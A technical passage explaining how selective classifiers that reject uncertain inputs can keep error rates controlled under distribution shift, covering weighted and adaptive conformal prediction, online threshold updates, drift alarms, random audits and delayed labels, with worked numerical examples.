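Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each input. The operator first gives every example in a labelled calibration set a strangeness score, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. For a miss rate of 10%, the cutoff is roughly the score that 90% of the examples don't exceed. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is within the cutoff. If the old and new data are exchangeable, the set omits the right label at most 10% of the time. A simple selective classifier answers when the set contains exactly one label and rejects the input otherwise. (Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for the share of sets that contain the right label. Here it still means the share of inputs accepted.)

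Suppose the developers of the plant app calibrate it on 900 summer photographs and 100 winter ones. At their cutoff, the sets miss the right plant in 7% of the summer photographs and 37% of the winter ones, or 10% overall. If half of the new photographs are from winter, the miss rate at the same cutoff rises to 22%.

The remedy of Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, is to count each calibration example in proportion to its density ratio $w$. Summer photographs have fallen from 90% of the stream to 50%, so each counts as 0.56 of an example, and each winter photograph counts as 5. For a new input $x$, calibration example $i$ gets the share

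$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The new input gets the remaining share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, and the method treats its score as infinitely high. The cutoff is the 90% point of the weighted scores. Summer and winter now influence the cutoff equally, because they make up equal parts of the new stream, and the miss rate returns to at most 10%.

The share set aside for the new input acts as a safeguard. If it exceeds 10%, the cutoff is infinite, so the set contains every label and the system rejects the input. When the calibration weights add up to 1,000, this happens to any input that has become more than 111 times as likely as before.

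Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which gives 360 for the 1,000 plant photographs, because half of the total weight rests on 100 of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach to label shift, with weights that follow the change in each class's frequency.

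The guarantee assumes the operator knows the density ratio. To estimate it, Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. The classifier needs many new inputs, but they don't have to be labeled.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with prediction intervals meant to contain the right value 90% of the time. After an artificial shift in two of the five input variables, ordinary intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time, averaged over 5,000 trials. Weighting the data by the true density ratio, which is how much more common each input is after the shift than before, raised this to 90.8%. Estimated ratios raised it to 91.0%. The test was favourable because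 it had few variables and the shift had exactly the form assumed by logistic regression, one of the two classifiers used to estimate the ratio. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data. That would have made the input's weight infinite, so the probabilities were capped at 0.99. Some of the random forest's intervals were also much longer. The density ratio is far harder to estimate for images, which have thousands of variables.

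*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) does not rely on one estimated ratio. The operator names a family of possible covariate shifts in advance, and the method controls the miss rate under every shift in the family. As with the density-ratio bound, neither approach helps with concept shift or covers inputs that have no counterpart in the old data. *KMM-CP* (2026) assumes there are no such inputs when it restates the weighted guarantee.

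### Correcting the miss rate as labels arrive

If the right answer arrives soon after each prediction, the operator can correct the miss rate without knowing what has changed. This is the idea behind adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced. The method replaces the fixed target $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$ and changes it after every label:

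$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. A lower level means larger sets. If a shift causes five misses in a row, the level falls from 0.1 to 0.055, and the next set includes every label up to the 94.5th percentile of the scores instead of the 90th. Nine hits undo one miss, so the level stays steady only when one set in ten misses.

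The long-run guarantee follows from the fact that the level can't wander far. Below zero, the set contains every label and can't miss, so the level rises again. Above one, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and adding up all the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\left|\frac{\text{misses}}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

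If the level starts at 0.1, the bound after 10,000 steps is $0.91/100$, or about 0.009, so the miss rate lies between 9.1% and 10.9%. The same sum gives a tighter limit on excess misses. The level can fall by at most 0.11 from its start, so there can be at most 11 misses beyond the expected 1,000.

This holds for any stream, including one with concept shift, but only for the average over a long period. In the first 100 steps, 11 extra misses would raise the miss rate from 10% to 21%. A useless rule that returned every label on nine steps out of ten and no label on the tenth would also satisfy the long-run average. A larger step size reacts faster to a shift, but it makes the level swing, so that some sets are too large and others too small.

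Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, with a step of 0.005 and a model of price swings that they refitted on the previous 1,250 trading days. Ordinary conformal intervals for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, the miss rate over any two-year period stayed within the variation expected by chance. They showed results for four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all twelve.

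### A 10% miss rate can mean 20% wrong answers

Neither method controls selective risk. Suppose there are two classes and the system answers only when the prediction set contains a single label. A set with both labels always includes the true one, so if no set is empty, every miss falls on an input the system answers. If 10% of all sets miss and half of the inputs get a single label, then 10,000 inputs produce 1,000 errors among 5,000 answers, a selective risk of 20%.

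The problem grows as the system answers fewer inputs. If the stream gets harder and only a quarter of the inputs get a single label, an overall miss rate of 10% allows up to 40% of those answers to be wrong. An operator monitoring the adaptive method would still see a miss rate exactly on target.

When the shift is a known covariate shift, the operator can weight the selective risk directly. Suppose the plant app accepts 810 of the 900 summer photographs with 8 errors, and 60 of the 100 winter ones with 6 errors. A plain count gives a selective risk of 14 in 870, or 1.6%. With weights of 0.56 for summer and 5 for winter, the estimate for the new stream is 34.4 in 750, or 4.6%. Most of this figure comes from the six winter errors, and with only three the estimate would be 2.6%.

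*Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) uses such weights to guarantee a limit on the expected share of false selections from a batch of inputs, such as false leads among the candidates selected in a drug search. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, bound the expected share of sets that miss the true value among prediction sets small enough to be useful. Both methods work on batches, but a live system has to decide on each input as it arrives.

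### Controlling errors among accepted answers online

*CAP* (2024) processes inputs one at a time and controls the expected share of misses among the selected inputs when all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. This control failed in the paper's simulations of shift. A variant that also adjusts its working level after each label stayed reliable in the simulated settings, which included a slow drift and a time series. These simulations used numerical predictions, so they don't test a classifier that rejects inputs.

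A newer method, OnlineSCI, has a version designed for selective classification. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, apply the adaptive idea to the confidence threshold $q$ and update it only after accepted inputs:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma_j(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

Now $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the accepted answer was wrong, and $j$ counts the accepted inputs. With a 10% limit and a constant step of 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009 and a right one lowers it by 0.001. Rejected inputs don't change it. If the threshold falls below zero, the method raises it whether or not the answer was right.

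Suppose the threshold starts at 0.8. After 23 wrong answers in a row it is above 1, so no confidence score can pass it and the system rejects everything. Because the system can reject everything, a guarantee is possible for any stream, even an adversarial one. Starting from 0.8, the system can make at most 21 errors beyond the permitted 10% before it stops answering.

It then stays stopped, because a system that accepts nothing never updates its threshold. Humbert and colleagues prove that any method that bounds the error on every possible stream and still gives useful answers runs this risk. They suggest restarting with parameters based on all the data so far, perhaps alongside an alarm for shifts. Each restart gives the system a new allowance of extra errors.

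Their own version uses steps that shrink as the number of accepted inputs grows. For nonincreasing steps and confidence scores between 0 and 1, the bound after $N$ accepted inputs is

$$\text{selective risk so far} \le \alpha + \frac{1+\gamma_1}{N\gamma_N}.$$

The classification experiment uses steps of $\gamma_j = 0.5\,j^{-3/4}$. After 10,000 accepted inputs, the second term of the bound is still 0.30, so the guarantee only limits selective risk to 40%. With a constant step of 0.01, that term would be 0.0101 and the limit about 11%.

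Shrinking the steps lets the threshold settle on stable data, so the error probability is close to 10% for each new answer and not only on average. By the 10,000th accepted input, however, the step is 0.0005, and raising the threshold by 0.1 would take more than 200 wrong answers. An operator has to choose between a threshold that settles and one that can follow a drift.

The stable-data result also requires a target that some inputs can meet. If even the clearest scans leave a 12% chance of error, no threshold brings selective risk down to 10%. And the theory assumes that the model's estimated probabilities approach the true ones over time.

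In a simulation with two heavily overlapping classes, where even the best classifier would be wrong about 24% of the time, OnlineSCI kept selective risk close to the 10% limit. Adaptive conformal inference with single-label answers went far above it. The simulated data did not drift, so selection alone caused the excess. A classifier that learned from every new label gave many more correct answers than one trained once on ten examples, although both met the limit. Humbert and colleagues also tested OnlineSCI on electricity prices, issuing an interval only when the previous price was below a set level. The share of misses among the issued intervals stayed near 10% with OnlineSCI and rose well above it with adaptive conformal inference.

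### How far one example can move the threshold

An operator who collects fresh labels after a drift can also set a new fixed threshold. The obvious choice is the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of the accepted calibration examples are wrong. That threshold may meet the 10% limit partly by luck, and *Learn then Test* addresses this by testing candidate thresholds. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026), however, the obvious choice is nearly safe if no single example has much influence on it.

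To measure this influence, the operator ranks the $n$ calibration examples and one new example by confidence, removes each in turn, and records how many places the chosen threshold moves. If $K$ is the largest such move, the stated bound is

$$\text{selective risk} \le \alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 examples and a 10% limit, the extra term is about half a percentage point when $K$ averages 3 and 9 points when it averages 50. $K$ depends on ranking quality. If errors are concentrated at low confidence, the error rate crosses the limit at a clear point in the ranking. If examples at every confidence level are wrong about 10% of the time, the error rate stays near the limit, and one example can move the threshold a long way. Drift that damages the ranking therefore weakens this guarantee even after the operator has collected new labels.

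The extra term in the stated bound appears too small. The proof compares the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong with 10% of the share that are accepted. Turning this into an error rate among accepted inputs means dividing the extra term by coverage, so an extra 0.6 points becomes 0.75 points at 80% coverage and 6 points at 10% coverage.

On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was 0.006. Average accuracy on accepted images was just below 90% without it and just above with it. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative. Under its guarantee, a threshold chosen from the operator's own calibration sample will probably meet the limit. Angelopoulos's guarantee is an average over many possible samples, so a particular hospital could be unlucky and exceed the limit.

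The proof requires exchangeable data, so after a reset it holds only until the stream moves again. Angelopoulos expects that weights could extend the proof to shifted data but leaves this to future work.

### Reviewers label the wrong cases

OnlineSCI requires the correct label for every accepted input, but a review queue supplies labels only for rejected ones. If silent errors in the base example double from 200 to 400 while the rejected cases stay the same, the operator receives the same labels as before.

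Simple ways of filling the gap set the threshold wrongly. Suppose the operator feeds the reviewers' labels into the update and counts a rejected case as an error if the model would have got it wrong. In the base example, the model would have got 40% of rejected cases wrong, so the threshold keeps rising towards the point where the system rejects everything, even without drift. If the operator instead assumes that accepted answers are right unless someone complains, unreported errors pull the threshold down. When complaints reveal only half the errors, the update holds reported errors at 10%, which leaves true errors at 20%.

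Some applications don't have this problem. In metals trading, for example, the price reveals the right answer whether or not the system trades. In most others, the operator has to pay for audits of accepted inputs and can adjust the threshold only as fast as the audited labels arrive.

Delayed labels cause a similar difficulty, because the updates assume that each label arrives before the next input. A lender who learns about defaults a year later will have accepted a year's worth of applications before the first correction, and that correction will be based on last year's applicants.

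Theory offers a way to learn from rejected cases alone, provided that the system sometimes rejects inputs it could have answered. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study a system that sees the right label only when it rejects. It starts with a list of $N$ candidate rules, each of which answers some inputs and rejects others. For each input, the algorithm does the following:

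1. If all the remaining rules agree on a label or on rejection, it does what they say.
2. If they disagree, it rejects the input with a small probability $p$, sees the right label and deletes every rule that would have answered wrongly.
3. Otherwise, it gives one of the labels that the remaining rules propose.

The random rejections send a reviewer some inputs that the system would have answered. With $p = 0.05$, a rule that keeps making mistakes on disputed inputs makes 20 on average before a random rejection reveals one.

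The adversary in this model may choose every input and every label, and may base each choice on everything the system has done so far. Even so, the algorithm limits the number of wrong answers, $M$, and the number of extra rejections, $A - A^*$. Here $A^*$ is the number of rejections made by the best rule on the list that never gives a wrong answer over the whole stream of $T$ inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

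$$M \le \frac{9N\ln(2N/\delta)}{p}, \qquad A - A^* \le pT + \sqrt{2p(1-p)T\ln(2/\delta)} + 2\ln(2/\delta).$$

For ten rules, a million inputs, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this allows about 9,500 wrong answers and 50,500 extra rejections. Halving $p$ roughly halves the extra rejections and doubles the permitted errors. Gangrade and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If wrong answers grow no faster than $T^{\mu}$, extra rejections must in general grow about as fast as $T^{1-\mu}$. This holds even against a much weaker opponent that draws every input and label from one fixed distribution, although the limits then depend less on the number of rules.

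The comparison with an error-free rule has a weakness under drift. After the new expense policy, every rule that approves business-class receipts makes a mistake, even if it is otherwise good. Unless the list includes a rule that rejected those receipts from the beginning, the best error-free rule may be one that rejects nearly everything. The algorithm would then meet its guarantee by sending nearly everything to reviewers. It also treats every reviewer label as correct, so a single mislabelled case can permanently remove a good rule.

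### Unfamiliar inputs with honest labels

A weaker adversary makes it possible to say more about unnecessary rejections. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026), an adversary can insert any number of inputs of its choice among ordinary draws from one distribution. The system isn't told which inputs were inserted. The labels are always correct, because one fixed function from a known class determines them for every input, inserted or not.

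Yu and Blanchard count all wrong answers, but they count rejections only on ordinary inputs, not on those an adversary inserts. This suits a hospital whose new scanner produces strange images of familiar diseases, but not one with few reviewers, because the adversary may insert half the stream or more and nothing limits how many of those inputs reach the reviewers. The model also assumes that the labelling function never changes, which excludes concept shift.

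Earlier work had solved this problem for systems that know the distribution of ordinary inputs in advance. Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, doesn't need to know it. Its bounds depend on the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest group of inputs that the class of functions can label in every possible way. For any $a$ between 0 and $1/3$, the operator can tune the algorithm so that

- wrong answers grow at most in proportion to $T^{3a}$;
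- unnecessary rejections grow at most in proportion to $d^2T^{1-a}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

At $a = 1/4$, both grow as $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 for a million inputs, ignoring the constants and the factor $d^2$. Errors therefore become a smaller share of the stream as it grows, but slowly. These bounds hold when the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. If the adversary reacts to the system's behaviour, Yu and Blanchard prove similar bounds only for classes with more structure, such as linear classifiers.

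They also show that no algorithm can always keep both wrong answers and unnecessary rejections very low. For some class with a VC dimension of 1 and any $a$ between 0 and 1, an adversary can force at least $T^{a}/32$ wrong answers or at least $T^{1-a}/2$ unnecessary rejections on average. With a million inputs and $a = 1/2$, the adversary can force at least 31 wrong answers or at least 500 unnecessary rejections on average.

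In the main version, the system sees the right label after every input. A second version has nearly the same bounds but reveals the label only if the system has answered. A review queue does the opposite, supplying labels for the inputs the system declined to answer, so the result doesn't solve the reviewers' problem. The second version fits a forecaster or trader who finds out the result only after acting.

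### Retraining the model instead

A new threshold can change only which answers the system gives, while retraining can make the model right more often. Retraining is therefore the only real remedy when accuracy has fallen too low for any threshold to help, but it needs more labels. Weighted conformal prediction needs no new labels, and OnlineSCI at 80% coverage needs 8,000 for every 10,000 inputs. A retrained model needs one set of labels for training and another for setting its threshold, because the old threshold was based on the previous model's scores.

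Operators can save effort by retraining only when the data seem to have changed. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model to predict default on the loans from before 2010, then simulated its use in each of the next nine years. Recalibration, which refitted the predicted probabilities to the previous year's outcomes, counted as 1 unit of cost, and retraining on the previous three years counted as 5. The last policy measured how much each year's inputs differed from recent ones and checked the model's AUC and calibration error. It recalibrated after a moderate change if calibration was poor, and retrained after a large one.

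| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Year-to-year change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when the data change | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the selective policy had the steadiest results, at about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining. Steadiness here is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the average year-to-year change in calibration error. The policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in nine years, and it kept more than half of the gain in AUC.

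The evidence that the policy is steady is weak. Its cutoffs were chosen from 23 alternatives using the same nine years on which it was then scored. Its 95% interval for year-to-year change runs from 0.026 to 0.069, almost the same as the 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. The reported cost of 12 units is also unclear, since one retraining and two recalibrations should come to 7. The total makes sense if it includes the initial training, which isn't counted for the policy without updates.

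Steadiness is a questionable goal for a system with a fixed threshold, because a model can be badly calibrated by the same amount every year. The selective policy's calibration error was only slightly lower than that of the model nobody updated. Yearly recalibration lowered the error much more and for less money, though its results varied more and it barely changed the ranking of borrowers. The study didn't include rejection, so it can't show which policy would have kept selective risk lowest.

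The simulation also gives the lender information that a real one would lack. It uses the outcomes of one year's loans to update the model for the next, but a loan issued in December has had hardly any time to default by January. A real lender would have to wait, or train on early signs such as missed payments.

The malware detectors got worse despite monthly retraining, which suggests that more frequent retraining doesn't remove the feedback problem either. In lending, labels can be missing both for applications the model decides and for those it passes to a reviewer, because the loan data cover only loans that the lender granted. If the reviewer turns down an uncertain application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, and the next model has one fewer difficult case to learn from.

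## How can an operator tell whether the gain is still there?

Retraining or resetting the threshold helps only if the operator notices that the system needs it. Without labels, the operator can check the rejection rate, the histogram of confidence scores, how often the model predicts each class, and how far new inputs lie from the old data, all on the same day. Reviewers later label the rejected inputs, but selective risk is the error rate on accepted inputs, so measuring it requires an audit of those.

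The table compares these sources of information on the drift cases described earlier.

| Case | Share rejected (same day) | Model's error rate on rejected inputs (after review) | Selective risk (after an audit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 20% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Errors double, ranking holds | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Errors double, scores rise | 10% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Errors double, ranking lost | 20% | 20% | 20% |
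| New expense policy | 20% | 40% | 6.25% |

The rejection rate changes in only one of the four drifts. When the ranking is lost, even the full histogram of scores can stay the same, because errors can spread evenly across the scores without changing how many inputs receive each one.

Reviewers' labels add information if the system records the answer that the model would have given. If the share of those answers that reviewers find wrong falls from 40% to 20%, reviewers are catching fewer mistakes per case, although easier inputs could also cause the fall. After the new expense policy, even the reviewers' labels stay the same.

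### Testing whether the scores have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for confidence scores. At every score, it compares the share of old scores below that value with the share of new ones, and takes the largest difference. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new scores, a difference above about six percentage points is significant at the 5% level. In the case where scores rise, the share below the threshold falls from 20% to 10%, so the test would very probably detect the change.

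For classifiers with many classes, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's probability and divided the significance level by the number of classes. In its image experiments, tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier detected shifts better than the alternatives. One alternative was a domain classifier, which learns to tell old inputs from new ones on half of the data and is then tested on the other half. If it gets 120 of 200 right, the data have almost certainly changed, because random guessing does that well only about 0.3% of the time.

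Tests on a classifier's outputs can miss a shift, since many different inputs produce the same output. They can also flag unimportant shifts. With 100,000 scores in each set, a difference of 0.6 percentage points is enough to raise an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues note that real distributions change constantly, often harmlessly, and that nobody can compute the error on new data without labels. They suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's answers on those. This quickly shows whether the unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but it doesn't estimate selective risk, because the sample contains only the most unusual inputs.

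### Working back from predicted classes

The frequencies of the predicted classes are more informative when the operator has reason to believe in label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia detector that flags 0.1% of chest X-rays for months and then, one week in January, flags 5%. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, the detector still flags the same share of sick patients and the same share of healthy ones. With $\pi$ for the new share of patients who have pneumonia,

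$$\text{share flagged} = \pi\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{sick}) + (1-\pi)\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{healthy}).$$

Old labelled data supply the two probabilities. If the detector flags 60% of sick patients and 0.04% of healthy ones, then a flagged share of 5% means $\pi$ is about 8.3%. The detector now misses pneumonia in 3.3% of all patients, compared with 0.04% before. Under pure label shift, the operator can therefore estimate the new error rate without any new labels.

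Lipton and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the model's predictions have changed. The result also requires old examples of every class and a model whose predictions distinguish the classes. For example, a detector that flags sick and healthy patients equally often would flag the same share of patients during an epidemic as before it.

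The estimate is reliable only if the assumption holds. If a new scanner leaves marks that the detector mistakes for pneumonia, the detector could also flag 5% of patients, and the calculation would falsely indicate an epidemic. A change in predicted frequencies is still worth an alarm, since a test of this kind caught most of the class-frequency changes that the distance alarms in SHIFT-JEV missed.

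### Alarms that add up small changes

A gradual drift may never make any single day look unusual, so a cumulative-sum alarm adds up small deviations over time. Suppose a system normally rejects 200 of every 1,000 inputs. After each batch of 1,000, the operator subtracts 210 from the number of rejections and adds the result to a running total. The operator resets the total to zero if it becomes negative and raises an alarm when it passes 60.

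If the average rises to 220 rejections, the total grows by about 10 per batch and the alarm goes off after about seven batches. An alarm based on single batches, set at three standard deviations (238 rejections), would miss the same rise in about nine batches out of ten. A second running total should track falls, because a falling rejection rate may mean that more errors are getting through. Neither total can detect drift that doesn't change the rejection rate.

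A conformal martingale tests exchangeability instead of a single rate. Each new input gets a p-value, which is the share of earlier inputs that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each input, multiplies it by 1.5 if the p-value is below one half and by 0.5 otherwise.

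On exchangeable data this is a fair bet, so a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If a shift puts 70% of the p-values below one half, the stake reaches 20 after about 40 inputs. While the data is not shifting, the stake shrinks towards zero, so the operator has to restart the bet regularly and accept a new risk of false alarm each time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the changes such tests detect are not necessarily harmful.

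### Is the change harmful?

Distance from the old data is a poor measure of how much a shift harms a model. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives one example where distance overstates the harm and another where it understates it. Blacking out the corners of handwritten digit images changes the data but barely affects a classifier, because the digits are in the middle. In a heart-disease dataset, each of the nine variables has a similar distribution in two groups of hospitals, yet a classifier's AUC falls from 0.85 in one group to 0.42 in the other.

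Several models can fit the old data equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Ginsberg's method, the Detectron, uses this to detect shift. It trains five new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the old data and disagree with it on a new batch. If they disagree on more of the new batch than they do on 95% of comparable batches of old data, the method raises an alarm. With 50 unlabelled photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10, it detected the shift in 83% of runs at a 5% false-alarm rate.

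Training new classifiers for every check is expensive and requires access to the old training data. D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoids both problems. During training, the last layer of the network learns a distribution over possible class scores instead of a single set. The monitor then works as follows:

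1. It draws many sets of predictions for a batch of held-out old data and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main answers.
2. It repeats this for many old batches to learn what is normal.
3. It computes the same figure for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the figure falls in the top 5% of the old ones.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the monitor detects harmful shifts without flagging harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift that an operator can't check without labels. A weekly check at the 5% level also produces two or three false alarms a year on unchanged data. Both methods look for inputs whose answer is unclear from the old data, so they miss cases where the old data clearly support an answer that has since become wrong, such as approving a business-class receipt.

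### Why auditors must pick accepted cases at random

Because none of these signals measures selective risk, someone has to label a sample of accepted inputs. To estimate the model's overall error rate, the operator also has to weight that sample when combining it with the reviewers' labels. In the base example, reviewers label all 2,000 rejected inputs and find 800 model errors. If auditors label a random 1% of the 8,000 accepted inputs, they will typically find 2 errors in 80. Pooling the labels without weights gives 802 errors in 2,080, or 39%, although the model's real error rate is 10%. Each audited case represents 100 accepted inputs, so the operator should count it 100 times, which gives the correct total of $800 + 2 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ errors in 10,000.

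*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) measures this kind of bias on 284,807 credit-card transactions. In the simulation, every approved transaction eventually got a label, but only 10% of flagged ones did. Recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, came out 43 percentage points too low when calculated from only the labelled transactions. Weighting each transaction by the inverse of its chance of being labelled reduced the error to about half a percentage point.

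To calculate the weights, an operator must know each case's chance of selection, which it knows only if it runs the audit. Complaints and appeals also provide labels, but nobody knows how likely a given error is to produce one. Weighting can also make estimates very noisy. When Prati and de Faria gave recent transactions more weight, the estimate effectively covered about 1,000 transactions with fewer than two frauds on average, and estimated recall was off by 29 points.

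### How many cases to audit

If the true error rate among accepted inputs were 2.5%, the chance of finding no errors in 119 randomly chosen cases would be

$$0.975^{119} \approx 0.049.$$

An audit of 119 cases with no errors supports the claim that the error rate is at most 2.5%, with 95% confidence. An audit with one error needs 188 cases to support the same claim. These standards are demanding, since a system with a true error rate of 1% would pass the 119-case audit just 30% of the time.

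Detecting a deterioration takes more cases. Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 2.5% to 5%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The usual normal approximation gives

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{0.025\times0.975}+0.842\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}\right)^2}{(0.05-0.025)^2} \approx 310.$$

The operator would audit 310 cases and raise an alarm at 13 or more errors. If the operator repeats the test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%, even if nothing changes.

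These calculations assume that auditors are always right. If the model's selective risk is 1% and auditors mislabel 2% of cases, the audit will show an error rate of about 3%, so the system will seem to exceed its risk limit. Auditors should also work without seeing the model's answer, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment made worse decisions when they saw a wrong prediction.

A small audit can easily contain no examples of a rare class. If a class makes up 1% of accepted inputs, there is a 30% chance that none of the 119 audited cases belongs to it, and auditing 299 cases reduces that chance to 5%. Prati and de Faria warn that standard software often reports recall as zero when a class is absent, which looks like a sudden failure. They recommend leaving the value out and stating how many verified examples each class has.

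### A month's wait for the first result

Suppose a system accepts 1,000 cases a day and each label takes 30 days to arrive. The system will give 30,000 answers before the operator sees the first audit result. If the error rate doubled from 2.5% to 5% on the first day, 1,500 of those answers would be wrong instead of 750.

Sampling adds to the wait. An operator who audits 10 cases a day needs 31 days to select 310 cases and another 30 days to get the last label. By then the system has given 61,000 answers, about 3,050 of them wrong. Selecting all 310 cases on one day would save a month, but the result would apply only to that day, and no audit can shorten the 30-day wait for labels.

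Research on data streams has often ignored delayed and missing labels. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, after a delay or never. The standard evaluation assumes they arrive immediately. It tests a model on each input, then trains it on the correct label before the next one. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) instead keeps each case in a queue until its label is due, then scores the prediction the model made when the case arrived. A live system should do the same, because the model may have changed in the meantime and only the original answer could have done harm.

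Labels also become misleading when some outcomes take longer to confirm than others. In the lung-cancer task described earlier, a cancer can show up within months, while a negative label takes six years. An operator who checked "no cancer" predictions after one year, using only confirmed outcomes, would find every checked prediction wrong, because the correct ones could not be confirmed yet. The safe approach is to wait until all labels for a given month are due, which makes the delay as long as the slowest label.

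Prati and de Faria offer a faster alternative. Until a label arrives, they use the model's class probabilities, recalibrated on the labels received so far, to estimate whether the prediction was correct. A prediction with 95% confidence counts as 0.95 of a correct answer and 0.05 of an error, and the real label later replaces this estimate. On the credit-card data, estimated recall was only one percentage point too low without label delays, but 14 points too low when labels arrived about 300 transactions late.

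The bias of this method depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. If labels take longer to arrive than the period under evaluation, the estimate is based only on the model's confidence. In the earlier example where calibration failed, accepted answers had an average confidence of 97%, so an operator using this method would report a 3% error rate when the true rate was 13%.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

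A second model can reduce the number of labels an operator needs, even if the operator doesn't trust that model. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the second model labels many cases, and the operator uses a small set with true labels to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the second model disagrees with the deployed model on 4% of 10,000 accepted cases. On 300 audited cases, it also disagrees on 4%, but the deployed model's true error rate is 5%. The disagreement rate is therefore 1 percentage point too low on the audited cases, and adding that point to the 4% from the large set gives an estimated error rate of 5% for all accepted cases. If the second model is poor, the estimate is still right on average but less precise.

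The method turns these estimates into a lower limit on the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when that limit exceeds an upper limit on the old error rate plus a margin the operator chooses. The limits account for repeated checking, so the total chance of a false alarm stays below a fixed value however long the system runs. Zhang and colleagues mostly set this value at 25%, which is high.

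One test of the combined method used photographs with gradually increasing noise, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate crossed the allowed level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a version that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the test.

Because the method tracks the average since launch, a long period of low risk can hide a recent increase. Suppose selective risk is 2.5% for a year, then jumps to 5%, and the operator allows a rise of one percentage point. Even if the operator knew about every error, the average would take another 243 days to reach 3.5%. An operator who wants to catch sudden changes should restart the calculation regularly or monitor only a recent period.

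### A replay before launch

Before launch, an operator with dated records can find out how the rejection rule would have performed over past months. Herzog and colleagues' AURORA simulation works much like this, except that its labels arrive immediately. A realistic replay has five steps:

1. Split the records by date. Train the model on the oldest ones, set the threshold on the next period and keep the rest for the test.
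2. Set the threshold using only labels that would have arrived by the simulated launch date. With a 30-day delay, this excludes the last month before launch.
3. Run through the remaining months in order and release each label on the day it would have arrived. If the plan includes retraining or threshold resets, carry them out on schedule with only those labels.
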